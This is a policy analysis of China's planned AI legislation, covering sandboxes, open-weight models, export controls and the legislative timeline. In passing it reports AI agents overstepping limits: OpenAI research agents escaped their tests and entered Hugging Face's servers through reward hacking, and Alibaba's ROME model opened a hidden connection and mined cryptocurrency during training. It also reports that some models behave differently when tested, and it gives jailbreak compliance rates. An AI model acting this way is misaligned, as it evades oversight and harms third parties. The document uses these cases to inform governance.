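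Chinese writers often use 沙盒 (*shahe*) for both regulatory sandboxes and isolated test environments, which causes confusion. Another word, 沙箱 (*shaxiang*), is also common in computing, and the rules on human-like services use 沙箱 for their test platform. Yang's *Economic Daily* commentary opens with the OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke out of their tests, then moves to sandboxes whose results other provinces will not accept, although a nationally recognised certificate would not have kept those models off the internet.

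Yang also calls for national standards on isolation, with minimum security settings and a method for grading risk. CAICT has published an industry standard for the environments in which AI agents run, covering six areas that include isolation and control of permissions. Regulators could make a standard like this a condition of entry to a legal sandbox. A company would then have to prove that its technical sandbox worked before its agent dealt with the public.

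### One model in every sector

An advantage of sector sandboxes is that sector regulators are well placed to judge whether a system fits its task, as the Zhejiang scholars want. Health officials know which prescription errors can kill, and financial regulators know how a bad loan can ruin a customer.

Sector-by-sector sandboxes could miss flaws in a general-purpose model that a hospital, a bank and a power company all build on. Three regulators would test three products, each with its own instructions, tools and users, but might not examine the shared model. If the same hidden text could trick the model in all three products, each regulator might treat the problem as a fault in the one product it tested. The developer could also replace the model halfway through a trial, and earlier results might no longer apply.

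A central body could test the shared model once and pass the results to the sector regulators, who would then test only what was specific to their field. Wang's promise that departments would recognise one another's results could help. In November 2025, the European Commission similarly proposed letting its AI Office run an EU-wide sandbox for certain AI systems, including those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

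A sector trial could still expose some failures of control. For example, a power company's operators and the regulator could see if an agent ignored an order to stop or used a password without permission. Because such a finding would matter well beyond the power sector, the sandbox's rules would need to require the company to report it to the model's developer and other regulators.

But a sector sandbox would probably miss the most serious cases. It admits products that companies want to sell, and OpenAI's research model was never meant for release. A narrow trial also gives an agent few chances to misbehave, and TC260 has warned that some models act differently when they detect a test. Limiting the number of users would not protect outsiders either. A cap of 500 patients, for example, would not have kept an agent out of the servers of Hugging Face, which was not taking part in OpenAI's test.

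Regulators testing for loss of control would need access to models before release, strong technical isolation and long tasks in which staff repeatedly tried to interrupt the system. The EU's law allows for this because its sandboxes can cover development and training as well as testing. But joining is voluntary, and a large laboratory with its own lawyers and test environments has little reason to let a regulator watch. China could require such trials for the most capable models, but that would be very different from the room for trial and error that Wang offered companies.

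## What the rules would mean for DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba

Mandatory trials would mainly affect the companies that build China's most capable models. ifeng says the planned rules would cover DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, but it does not attribute this list to Wang Ruomeng, and no published legal text mentions the three companies. Chinese laws normally define the activities they regulate rather than name companies. Almost any definition would still cover these three, because they all train large models, run public chatbots in China and publish the weights (trained parameters) of at least some models.

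### Their models and safety work

| | DeepSeek | Moonshot AI | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models in 2026 | V4 Pro | Kimi K3 | The Qwen family |
| Weights | Open | Open | Open for many models, closed for some of the strongest |
| How users reach them | App, programming interface, download, other companies' clouds | App with paid subscriptions, programming interface, download | App, programming interface, download, Alibaba's own cloud |
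| Safety work made public | Tests of an earlier model, methods against reward hacking | Tests of an earlier model, limits on cyber offence | A filter model, an account of an agent that misbehaved in training |

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, competes largely on price. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic told to cut off non-U.S. access* puts the price of V4 Pro in mid-2026 at $3.48 per million output tokens, about a fourteenth of what Anthropic charged for Fable 5. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) Other companies can download DeepSeek's models and sell access to them, so DeepSeek can do little to pass the cost of new rules on to customers.

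In September 2025, *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1, an earlier reasoning model, along with safety tests. DeepSeek rated the model's safety as moderate on its own and much better when a separate system filtered the conversations. That filter runs on DeepSeek's servers, so anyone who downloads the weights has no filter unless they build one. The same month, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, against 8% for the American models in the comparison.

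DeepSeek has since worked on reducing reward hacking by agents, a problem closer to loss of control. Reward hacking is the kind of cheating that led OpenAI's models into Hugging Face. Concordia AI's newsletter covered DeepSeek's work in October 2026, but none of China's five AI rules requires it.

Moonshot, based in Beijing, unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters. In August, Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) placed it third on the Vals Index, a ranking of AI models, behind two Claude models. Moonshot's technical report on the earlier Kimi K2 includes red-team tests, in which people or programs attack a model to find its weaknesses. The attacks ranged from plain harmful requests to requests disguised in code.

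In late October, Concordia AI reported that Moonshot had restricted the use of Kimi for cyber offence. It is unconfirmed whether Moonshot built the limits into the model or only into its own service. The limits apply to downloaded copies only if they are part of the model, and only until someone retrains it.

Alibaba has the widest reach of the three. According to ifeng, users have downloaded Qwen models more than 600 million times and built over 170,000 other models from them. ifeng also cites research by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face that found Chinese open models made up 17.1% of global downloads over a year, compared with 15.8% for American models. The research came out in November 2025, so the figures are older than ifeng's phrase "the past year" suggests. Alibaba keeps some models closed, including Qwen3-Max, which customers can use only through its services.

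Alibaba published Qwen3Guard in September 2025 for people who run its open models. This separate model classifies prompts and answers as safe, controversial or unsafe, and one version checks an answer while the main model is still writing it. It helps careful users, but careless or hostile users can run the main model without it.

Alibaba's most revealing safety account concerns training, where the current rules barely apply. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by Alibaba researchers on an agent model called ROME, describes security alerts from the firewall protecting their training servers. The researchers first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker, but found that the model had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency while learning to use tools. Nobody had told it to do either. The team then tightened the isolation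 and added safety training. Outsiders might never have heard of the episode if the researchers hadn't chosen to describe it in a long paper about building agents.

All three companies' safety work is largely voluntary. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance linked to CAICT. They promised to set up safety teams, run red-team tests, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and study frontier risks. It is unconfirmed whether Moonshot signed. The commitments carry no penalties, and they are less specific than those that Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and 15 other companies made in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul commitments included a promise not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep its severe risks below set thresholds. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba did not sign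 them.

### The planned measures, company by company

All three companies offer chatbots to the Chinese public, so they already have the same basic duties. The table's third and fourth columns are inferences from Wang's outline.

| Planned measure | Already required of all three | What could be new | Where the companies differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle safety standards | Security assessment and filing of public services | Tests during training and internal use | Alibaba releases the widest range of models, so it might repeat the tests most often |
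| Disclosure of risks, incidents and vulnerabilities | Reports of larger network incidents and of flaws in products | Reports of dangerous behaviour in unreleased models | Alibaba might also have to report what customers' agents do on its cloud |
| Laws on data and algorithms | Lawful training data, algorithm filing | Unknown | Alibaba also holds shopping and mapping data |
| Law on computing power | General duties on network and data security | Unknown | Alibaba sells computing power as well as using it |
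| Ethical norms | Committee review of certain risky projects | Unknown | A small company is more likely to hire an outside committee |
| Sector sandboxes | Nothing | Room to try products that current rules block | Alibaba already sells in more sectors |
| Transition periods | Nothing | Time to adapt, perhaps an exemption for existing models | Most useful to a company with many old models in service |

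Periodic review of the rules and monitoring of jobs would be work for officials. They would affect the companies only indirectly.

A disclosure rule that covered training would have applied most clearly to the ROME episode. Alibaba's researchers had a firewall log showing that a model had crossed its limits, and no one outside the company was harmed. Such an event probably falls below every current reporting threshold. A regulator that received these reports from all the large developers could see whether the behaviour was becoming more common, which no single company can do.

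Rules on computing power could apply to Alibaba as both a model developer and a cloud provider. If developers had to register large training runs, Alibaba would have to do so for Qwen. It is also China's largest cloud provider and hosts other companies' models, including DeepSeek's and Moonshot's. It might therefore have to check who its customers are, notice unusually large training runs or cut off an agent that attacks someone. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule requiring American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those training powerful models.

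Such a duty would give Alibaba sensitive information about its competitors. A rival's training run shows roughly when its next model will be ready and how much the rival is spending. A sensible rule would send the information straight to the regulator and keep it from the Qwen team. Alibaba's investment in Moonshot makes its position even more awkward. But Wang did not promise any of these duties in those remarks, and the law may do more to guarantee companies a supply of computing power than to police its use.

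### The draft export controls

The clearest new rules for these companies are in a separate draft from the commerce and science ministries. On 16 October 2026 they proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies that China bans or restricts for export. The commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) opened the draft for comment until 15 November. The draft would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict the export of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities.

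According to Xinhua, the ministry's spokesperson said the vast majority of AI technology would remain free to export. Restricted technology would be treated differently depending on how it leaves China. The table is based on the ministry's published answers.

| Route abroad | Treatment once the catalogue takes effect |
|---|---|
| Technology already public through open-source release or papers | Outside the controls |
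| New open-source release | Automatic licence, almost as soon as the company applies |
| Model on the company's own cloud abroad | Covered, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Model installed locally abroad in other cases | Covered, and the company needs a licence |
| Access through a programming interface, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on a user's device | Outside the controls |

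Most of this depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreign customer who sends questions to a model in Hangzhou receives answers but not a copy of the model, and the company can close the account at any time.

The treatment of open source is harder to justify on safety grounds. A company would need a licence to install a model for one foreign bank, a known customer with a contract, but would automatically get a licence to publish the same model worldwide, even though it could never take the model back. The ministry says the easier treatment is meant to support open-source innovation. The plan deliberately favours openness at the point where the government has the most power to stop a release.

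The ministry's answers do not make clear whether the malicious-code ban covers only tools and methods designed to produce such code, or also general-purpose models that are very good at writing it. This matters for open models because many general-purpose models can write harmful code if someone removes their safeguards. The broader reading could block a flagship release from DeepSeek or Moonshot.

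Since 16 October, companies have had a temporary duty to register the recipient, country, technology, intended use and expected value before exporting any technology listed in the draft. The duty covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad and changes of control to a foreign owner, including deals already under way. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is listed.

DeepSeek and MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, soon completed registration. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) describes this as state approval, citing a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), from a Chinese financial news agency, calls it a registration and describes a compliance process for open releases and overseas licensing. "Registration" fits the published rules better. The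 form collects commercial details, and the announcement does not mention a safety test, so foreign users should not treat registration as a safety certificate. Neither report mentions Moonshot or Alibaba.

Unlike Wang in the reported remarks, the commerce ministry used the word 失控 (loss of control). Its spokesperson said the export rules were needed partly because technology could get out of control, and proposed working with other countries to prevent the spread of AI technology and the loss of control over it. But the main example was hostile groups obtaining malicious code, which is a problem of misuse. Export controls can keep a tool from an attacker, but they don't make a model obey its operators.

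### An open model after someone changes it

Suppose a Beijing company publishes the weights of a coding model. A business in São Paulo downloads them, retrains the model until it stops refusing harmful requests, and sells access. One of its customers uses the model to break into a hospital's network in Lisbon.

| Duty | Could it bind the Beijing company? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Yes, if the new law requires it | The company still holds the only copies |
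| Export registration or licence | Yes, if the model contains listed technology | The company must act before it uploads the weights |
| Filing and labelling in China | Yes, for its own Chinese chatbot | The São Paulo service is a different provider |
| Warning users and correcting flaws | In part | It can publish a new version but cannot make anyone install it |
| Reporting the break-in | Only if it finds out | It receives no logs from São Paulo |
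| Stopping or withdrawing the model | No | The modified copy runs on other people's machines |

The duties that would still work all apply either before publication or to what the company itself does afterwards. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes the same point about American policy, arguing that controls have to work at the right chokepoints.

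A licence gives the developer little extra power to prevent misuse. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets people use and change software for almost any purpose. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 adds a condition that very large commercial users display the model's name. A stricter licence could forbid using the model for hacking, but Moonshot would have to discover the breach and sue in a foreign court, and a criminal would ignore the licence.

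Some precautions do remain in a model after its weights are released. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested models trained on data filtered to remove material useful for biological weapons. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such material, far more than models with ordinary safeguards, but they could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. The method is also a poor fit for the hospital case, because the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write and repair it, and removing all of it would make a model bad at coding.

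If the hospital sued the Beijing company, it would have to show that the company was at fault, under the Supreme People's Court's autumn 2026 opinion. Yablonskaya explains that the standard is stricter for AI in physical form, such as robots. The same model weights could therefore carry more legal risk in a warehouse robot than in a chatbot.

A chatbot gave a man false information about a university and, when he objected, offered him 100,000 yuan in compensation if the answer was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected his claim. It treated the chatbot as a service, which meant he had to prove the company was at fault, and it did not hold the company to the chatbot's offer. The company had warned users that answers could be wrong and had taken reasonable steps to improve accuracy.

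The hospital's lawyers would have a harder task, because they would need to show that the Beijing company was careless in publishing the model, even though another business removed the safeguards and a criminal carried out the attack. It is also unclear whether the court's approach to providers covers a company that only publishes weights. A Chinese court might also have to apply Portuguese law, since China's rules on cross-border cases generally call for the law of the place where the wrong occurred.

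A binding test before release would change this argument. The hospital would have clear evidence of carelessness if the company had skipped the test or published the model despite a bad result, but the company would have a good defence if the model had passed. The scholars' drafts could weaken this incentive to be careful. The 2024 draft led by Zhang Linghan exempts open-source AI, and version 2.0 of the CASS draft removes liability for those who provide open-source components free of charge and explain their functions and risks.

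### Z.ai's delayed release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai has already tried a check of this kind voluntarily. In August 2026 it said it would withhold the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. During those two weeks, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments, Axios reported.

Z.ai had good reason for caution, since it had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trailed both on a test of turning flaws into working attacks. By Z.ai's count, its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity.

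The public could download the GLM-5.3 weights by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The exact release date is unconfirmed, so it is unclear whether the delay lasted the planned two weeks.

A delay gives defenders time to use the model to find and repair flaws in widely used software before attackers have it. Two weeks is short, because many organisations take longer than that to install an available update. A delay also gives the developer a last chance to cancel the release if the tests go badly. It does not address changes people make to the model later.

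Z.ai chose the tests, the partners and the length of the delay, and could have ended it early. A law based on this precedent would have to specify which results trigger a delay, who sees them and whether a regulator can extend it. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights ten days after launching the model on its own service, but such a gap is not always a safety measure, because a company may want to sell subscriptions first.

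China could make staged release a rule by sorting open models by risk. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports signs that China may introduce "tiered governance" (分级管理). Developers could then still publish small models freely, while the most capable ones would have to pass tests or start with limited access. The tiers would be hard to define. Parameters are easy to count, but a smaller model trained specifically for hacking may be more dangerous than a huge one trained to write. Testing abilities would be more accurate, but more expensive and easier to dispute.

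### Openness and the cost of compliance

Since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, observers have repeatedly predicted that Beijing would force Chinese AI to become more closed. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that open releases have continued. Although some people took Xi's support for open source in Shanghai as settling the matter, Webster thinks China has not yet decided how to balance openness with security, because Xi's next proposal called for security and control and Chinese policy has long insisted on both openness and security.

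The October export rules produced a similar division. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argues that Beijing is not stopping the flow of open models but is making clear that it can. Concordia AI also concluded that the controls were not the end of open weights. The automatic licence supports both views. It places almost no burden on companies today, but it creates a procedure that officials could later make slower or stricter without banning anything.

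China has strong reasons not to restrict open models. They bring Chinese companies foreign users despite American limits on chips, and they support China's offer to share AI with developing countries. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) predicts that the spread of Chinese open models will reshape which countries rely on whose technology. It also describes a varied group of developers, so a rule written with DeepSeek in mind could easily suit the others poorly.

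New rules could burden Chinese developers by adding to the existing ones. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) reports that these developers are trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic while following more regulations than their foreign competitors. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told the newspaper that the tests OpenAI and Alibaba must run before release are "quite different". California requires companies to plan for AI that escapes human control, while China concentrates on information and data. If China added a requirement like California's without removing any of its own, its companies would have to meet both.

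Much of that cost would be fixed, because a safety team, an isolated test environment and a set of records cost about the same whether a company has ten million users or a billion. Unlike a small laboratory, Alibaba can spread the expense across its shops, maps and cloud business. The rules could also discourage companies from publishing weights if doing so required extra tests that selling access to the same model did not.

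Others expect the law mostly to write down what companies already do. Public chatbots have gone through assessment and filing for three years, and Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* finds that the authorities have moved from making rules to actively supervising companies. DeepSeek and Alibaba promised red-team tests in 2024. Clear rules can also save small companies money. The founder of a start-up that sells AI abroad told 财联社 that smaller developers had long had to guess what was allowed and had held back overseas business to be safe, and expected the DeepSeek and MiniMax registrations to give everyone a model to follow.

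The second view is persuasive for chatbots but much less so for training, internal use and open releases, where companies take few voluntary precautions. No Chinese rule requires companies to look for agents like ROME, and Z.ai's two-week delay was voluntary. Requiring such precautions of every leading developer would be a real change, even if the best of them had already taken some.

The delay might hurt an open-weight developer more than the paperwork. A one-month review before publication would have tripled the ten days that Moonshot planned to wait before publishing Kimi K3's weights. Scientific American reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights would let other companies serve the customers it was turning away. Alibaba has its own cloud, so it could keep selling access to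 a new Qwen model throughout the same review, and might even gain because no competitor could host the model.

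## From announcement to law: procedure, timing and events up to December 2026

A mandatory review before an open release would need a binding text, as would most of the other possible burdens on these companies. Wang Ruomeng's remarks have no legal force and are not a formal step towards a law. The formal process starts with a draft, and the government had not published one by 5 December 2026.

### How a bill becomes law

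A revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, now before the legislature, illustrates most of the steps from draft to law, and its chapter on autonomous vehicles makes it relevant to AI. The police ministry wrote the first version and published it for comment in March 2021. The Ministry of Justice reviews such drafts for the State Council by collecting other ministries' opinions, settling disagreements and checking that they fit existing law. The State Council then approves the bill and sends it to the NPC Standing Committee. Justice Minister He Rong presented the traffic bill there on 25 August 2026, according to People's Daily's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* (2026). This was nearly five and a half years after the police ministry published its draft.

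Other bodies can submit bills too. 第一财经's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议于11月2日至6日在北京举行* (2026) lists the agenda for the Standing Committee's session of 2 to 6 November, which included a tax bill from the State Council, a renewable energy bill from an NPC committee, and a criminal procedure bill from the Council of Chairpersons, the small group that sets the Standing Committee's agenda. An AI bill could arrive by any of these routes, but none was on the agenda for this session.

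At the first reading, the sponsor explains the bill and members discuss it. The Standing Committee then normally publishes the text and takes comments for at least 30 days. It opened the traffic bill to comment on 28 August, three days after He Rong presented it. Companies and the public would first see an official AI bill when the committee publishes it for comment, unless a ministry publishes an earlier version.

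Between readings, the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee revises the text with help from the Legislative Affairs Commission. On 4 November the committee's chair, Xin Chunying, reported on changes to four bills, and the Council of Chairpersons sent the new versions back to the session, Xinhua reported. The Standing Committee passed all four bills on 6 November. Xi Jinping then signed the presidential orders promulgating them, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Each law specifies when it takes effect.

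A bill needs the votes of a majority of all the committee's members to pass, and open defeats are very rare. Serious disagreement usually delays a bill before it reaches a vote. If a bill stalls for two years, the Council of Chairpersons can end its consideration. The Communist Party's leaders also have to approve major legislation, and they do so out of public view.

A bill normally has three readings, but one with broad support can pass after two, and a narrow amendment after one. The law against cross-border corruption had its first reading on 25 August, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), and passed 73 days later. A State Council package amending 15 laws passed within a single session, in November.

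Adding AI clauses to existing laws could therefore be very quick once leaders had agreed on the wording. The 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law took seven weeks in the legislature, and its article on AI was added at the second reading. But the CAC had published its first proposal for amending that law three years earlier. The legislature's own timetable is fairly predictable, but the time a bill takes to get there is hard to predict.

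### The timing of three comparable laws

The best comparisons for an AI Law are the three statutes that the current AI rules are based on. Each created duties for a wide range of companies and went through three readings.

| Law | First reading | Adoption | Entry into force | First reading to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | June 2015 | 7 November 2016 | 1 June 2017 | About 23 months |
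| Data Security Law | 28 June 2020 | 10 June 2021 | 1 September 2021 | About 14 months |
| Personal Information Protection Law | 13 October 2020 | 20 August 2021 | 1 November 2021 | Just under 13 months |

Companies had about seven months to prepare for the Cybersecurity Law after its adoption, but less than three for each of the other two laws. A transition period like the one ifeng reported could be longer, particularly if the AI Law covered training.

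The table does not include the wait before the first reading. In September 2018 the Standing Committee put the data security and personal information bills in the top category of its five-year plan. The data security bill had its first reading 21 months later, and the personal information bill after 25 months. If an AI bill took as long from the legislative plans of May 2026, its first reading would fall between February and June 2028. It may take longer, because those plans listed AI only as a preparatory item.

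The dates below are estimates that combine these precedents with assumptions about the first reading. No official has given any of them.

| Case | Assumed first reading | Pace afterwards | Adoption | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Mid-2027 | Personal Information Protection Law | Spring 2028 | Summer 2028 |
| Middle | Spring 2028 | Data Security Law | Spring 2029 | Summer 2029 |
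| Slow | End of 2028 | Cybersecurity Law | Spring 2030 | Late 2030 |

An AI Law could therefore plausibly take effect between mid-2028 and late 2030. Even the later date would fall within the 15th Five-Year Plan. The current Standing Committee's term ends in March 2028, and its successor will draw up a new five-year legislative plan, which could give the law higher priority or delay it.

The law could also come sooner. A short framework law like the Nanjing scholars' draft would give legislators less to argue about, and if it needed only two readings, it could pass within months of being submitted. It could also come much later or not at all, since the State Council first listed an AI Law in 2023 and none has passed. The next useful sign will be the Standing Committee's plan for 2027, probably in spring. If AI moves from the preparatory items to the bills due for a first reading, early passage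 becomes much more likely.

### What ministries could do sooner

Ministries can issue measures without going through the legislature. The 2023 generative AI measures took four months to go from draft to taking effect, the rules on human-like services took less than seven, and the labelling rules took about a year. If the NDRC's plan has practical effects in 2027, they will most likely come through such measures.

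Standards can be issued even faster, especially voluntary ones. TC260 can publish a practice guide without the formal approval that a national standard needs. For example, it could add loss of control to its 2025 guide on emergency response long before any law passes.

Under the Legislation Law, however, ministries cannot add to companies' duties without a basis in a law or a State Council decision, order or regulation. They also cannot create permits. Where no higher law or regulation exists, a 2021 State Council notice caps the fines they may set at 100,000 yuan in general and 200,000 yuan for harmful breaches that involve life, health or financial security. These caps explain why the penalties in the current AI rules are small and similar.

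These limits matter most before a model is released to the public. A ministry can fairly easily base a rule for public chatbots on the three statutes, because such services use networks and personal data. A rule that made a laboratory pause a training run would be harder to justify under those statutes. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law mentions monitoring AI risks, but as a task for the state. Duties during training and internal use are therefore the part of Wang's outline that most needs a new law, and they will probably take longest.

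The State Council could instead issue an administrative regulation, which can create permits and larger fines without readings in the legislature. This is not always faster. The CAC published draft regulations on network data security in November 2021, but they did not take effect until January 2025.

### Who would draft and enforce it

No official has publicly named the lead drafter. The Standing Committee's 2026 plan, as quoted in Legal Daily, leaves research and drafting to "relevant parties" (有关方面). The NDRC made the November announcement, but that does not make it the lead drafter.

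Precedent suggests that the legislature's own staff would lead the drafting. The Legislative Affairs Commission did so for all three comparable laws, working with the CAC on the personal information law, and the Council of Chairpersons submitted them. If the AI Law followed this route, it would not go through the Ministry of Justice's review, and ministries would comment on the commission's text. That could limit disputes over jurisdiction. It would also give influence to a commission where at least one official, Wang Hongyu, has argued for continuity with earlier policy.

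If a government body drafted the law, its content would probably depend on which body did so. The table's last column is inferred from each body's current work.

| Body | What it already has | What it might emphasise |
|---|---|---|
| NDRC | Planning powers over computing power, and management of the National Data Administration | Supply of data and chips, sandboxes, growth |
| CAC | The filing system, provincial branches, leadership of most AI rules | Public services, content, security assessments |
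| Industry ministry | The vulnerability platform, technical standards, CAICT's testing | Industrial uses, product security |
| Science ministry | A role in research policy and ethics | Ethics review before a project starts |
| Police and state security ministries | Powers to investigate crimes and threats to the state | Misuse, foreign products, data leaks |

Enforcement raises the same problem. The Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law make the CAC the coordinator and leave other ministries in charge of their own fields. The Data Security Law gives overall coordination to the party's national security leadership. An AI Law could copy either arrangement without creating a new agency, and the 2024 scholars' draft contains a similar arrangement. The CASS draft's National AI Office would be simpler, but it would take powers from ministries whose cooperation the bill would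 need.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the planned talks between China and the United States, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments. The people who know how to test advanced models often lack the power to act on the results, which belongs to agencies that lack the skill to test. For China, the paper lists the bodies in the table, the foreign ministry, the army and new technical networks, and finds that Beijing still has not clearly empowered any body to evaluate risks from frontier AI. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests leading companies' models under voluntary agreements but cannot block a release.

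This criticism goes further than Chinese scholars' complaints about duplicate paperwork and unclear regulatory responsibilities. A law could give the CAC final authority and end the duplication, yet still leave nobody able to judge whether a laboratory's test for loss of control was sound. Dai Xin's framework law would assign each decision to a particular body, but this would help only if that body had people who could interpret the test results.

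The industry ministry's position became less certain soon after the announcement, when the Standing Committee removed Li Lecheng as minister on 6 November. Xinhua gave no reason and named no successor, and there is no evidence that his removal was connected with AI legislation.

### Experts and prosecutors at Wuzhen

The first public discussion after Wang's remarks came the next day, at a forum on internet law during the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. The CAC hosted it with Beijing Normal University and Shanghai's high court. 孙 (2026), in *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会网络法治论坛举行*, lists Yang Jianwen, a deputy head of the CAC, among the opening speakers but does not report what Yang said. The CAC, which would probably enforce much of the law, could have explained the plan there, but the published accounts contain no explanation from it.

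Liu Taizong, who heads the economic crime department of the Supreme People's Procuratorate, said prosecutors would work with legislative and administrative bodies on legal frameworks "such as the AI law", according to China Daily's *Legal system must keep pace with AI growth* (2026). Wang did not use that title in the quoted remarks. Liu's use of it suggests that at least some officials expect a single statute, although the procuratorate does not lead the drafting and Liu gave no date.

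Liu was mainly concerned with crime. Liu listed opaque algorithms, poisoned training data, false outputs and criminals' use of deepfakes as the new problems. 央广网 added that prosecutors intend to punish people who steal companies' computing power or the trade secrets behind their models, so the plans would protect AI developers as well as restrain them.

Wu Shenkuo, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, said China needs to move from "soft law" (guidelines and voluntary standards) to a mix of soft and hard law, and that this move is under way. This fits Wang's outline, which includes standards and ethical norms alongside legislation. Wu also wants legal rules and court decisions to develop together. The courts had already started on 7 September, when the Supreme People's Court issued its opinion on AI disputes, which also covers personality rights, self-driving cars and copyright.

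Yu Jihong, the university's president, asked for rules graded by risk and adjusted over time. Guangming Online's *法治护航智能向善 全球共绘AI治理新图景* (2026) reports that Yu named three gaps to fill quickly: responsibility for decisions by autonomous agents, algorithmic transparency, and cross-border data. Some company representatives said responsibility for agents' decisions should follow each grant of authority along the chain from the user who assigns a task, to the agent, to the platforms and devices it calls on.

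The formula works well for shopping, where a platform that lets an agent spend 2,000 yuan when the user authorised 200 has exceeded the authority it received. It works badly for agents that ignore their limits. Nobody had authorised OpenAI's agents to enter Hugging Face, so tracing permissions alone would not show who was responsible for the break-in. A law would need a separate rule that holds the developer or operator responsible for what an agent does without permission.

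### Official follow-up in November

On 6 November, in its one vote on AI that session, the Standing Committee ratified the agreement that establishes the World AI Cooperation Organization. Ratification gives legal effect to China's membership in the organization, which China has promoted, but creates no safety duties for Chinese developers. The session's agenda also included two of the bills that Zhao Leji had put ahead of AI in March, on cross-border corruption and finance.

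The State Administration for Market Regulation also announced a guideline at its 24 November press conference on international AI standards. The guideline, developed with several other countries, covers generative AI risks such as deepfakes and model poisoning. According to Xinhua, the regulator called it the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. The proposal still has to pass through an international standards body, and the resulting standard would normally be voluntary. In Xinhua's account, the regulator did not mention Wang's plan or a standard for the whole life of AI systems.

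The most concrete follow-up came two days later, when the National Data Administration, which the NDRC manages, published draft opinions on data rules for AI and asked for public comment. According to Xinhua, the draft has 12 measures in three areas. It would apply China's system of data property rights to AI, keep data use in training and operation orderly and lawful, and encourage companies to pay for data. It would also clarify the relationship between those who process data and those they hire to do it, set up controls on risks from AI companies' output, and improve the rules on who is liable when data changes hands.

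This matches the first subject on Wang's list of separate laws, and it supports the view that data legislation would help companies obtain data as well as restrict its use. But "opinions" are policy documents, so officials could not fine a company under the final version alone. The summary does not cover testing models, stopping agents or reporting incidents.

By 5 December there was no sign of an official draft of the AI Law, a date for a first reading, a named lead drafter, a list of sectors for the sandboxes or a draft duty to report AI incidents. The Zhejiang scholars' second version, published on 7 November, was the only new full text for a general law, and it has no official status. A month is a short time in Chinese lawmaking, so their absence is only weak evidence that the plan has stalled. The Standing Committee usually meets every two months, which would put its next session in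 late December.

### The Xi–Trump meeting and the planned AI dialogue

The international part of the plan had more visible support from China's top leadership. Xi and Trump met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The wording closely follows that of his July speech in Shanghai. Xinhua's summary does not mention domestic legislation or report any reply from Trump on AI.

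The two leaders agreed to prepare an action plan for relations in general, though AI may not be its easiest part. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes continuing friction over American limits on advanced chips. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade would be simpler to advance than AI or semiconductor controls, and that both sides might start with something easy in order to build trust.

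US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had set out a more detailed programme on 10 November. He expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance a new dialogue in which the governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. They would also warn each other of serious incidents through a direct channel that Trump and Xi had agreed on in September. Trump had said then that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

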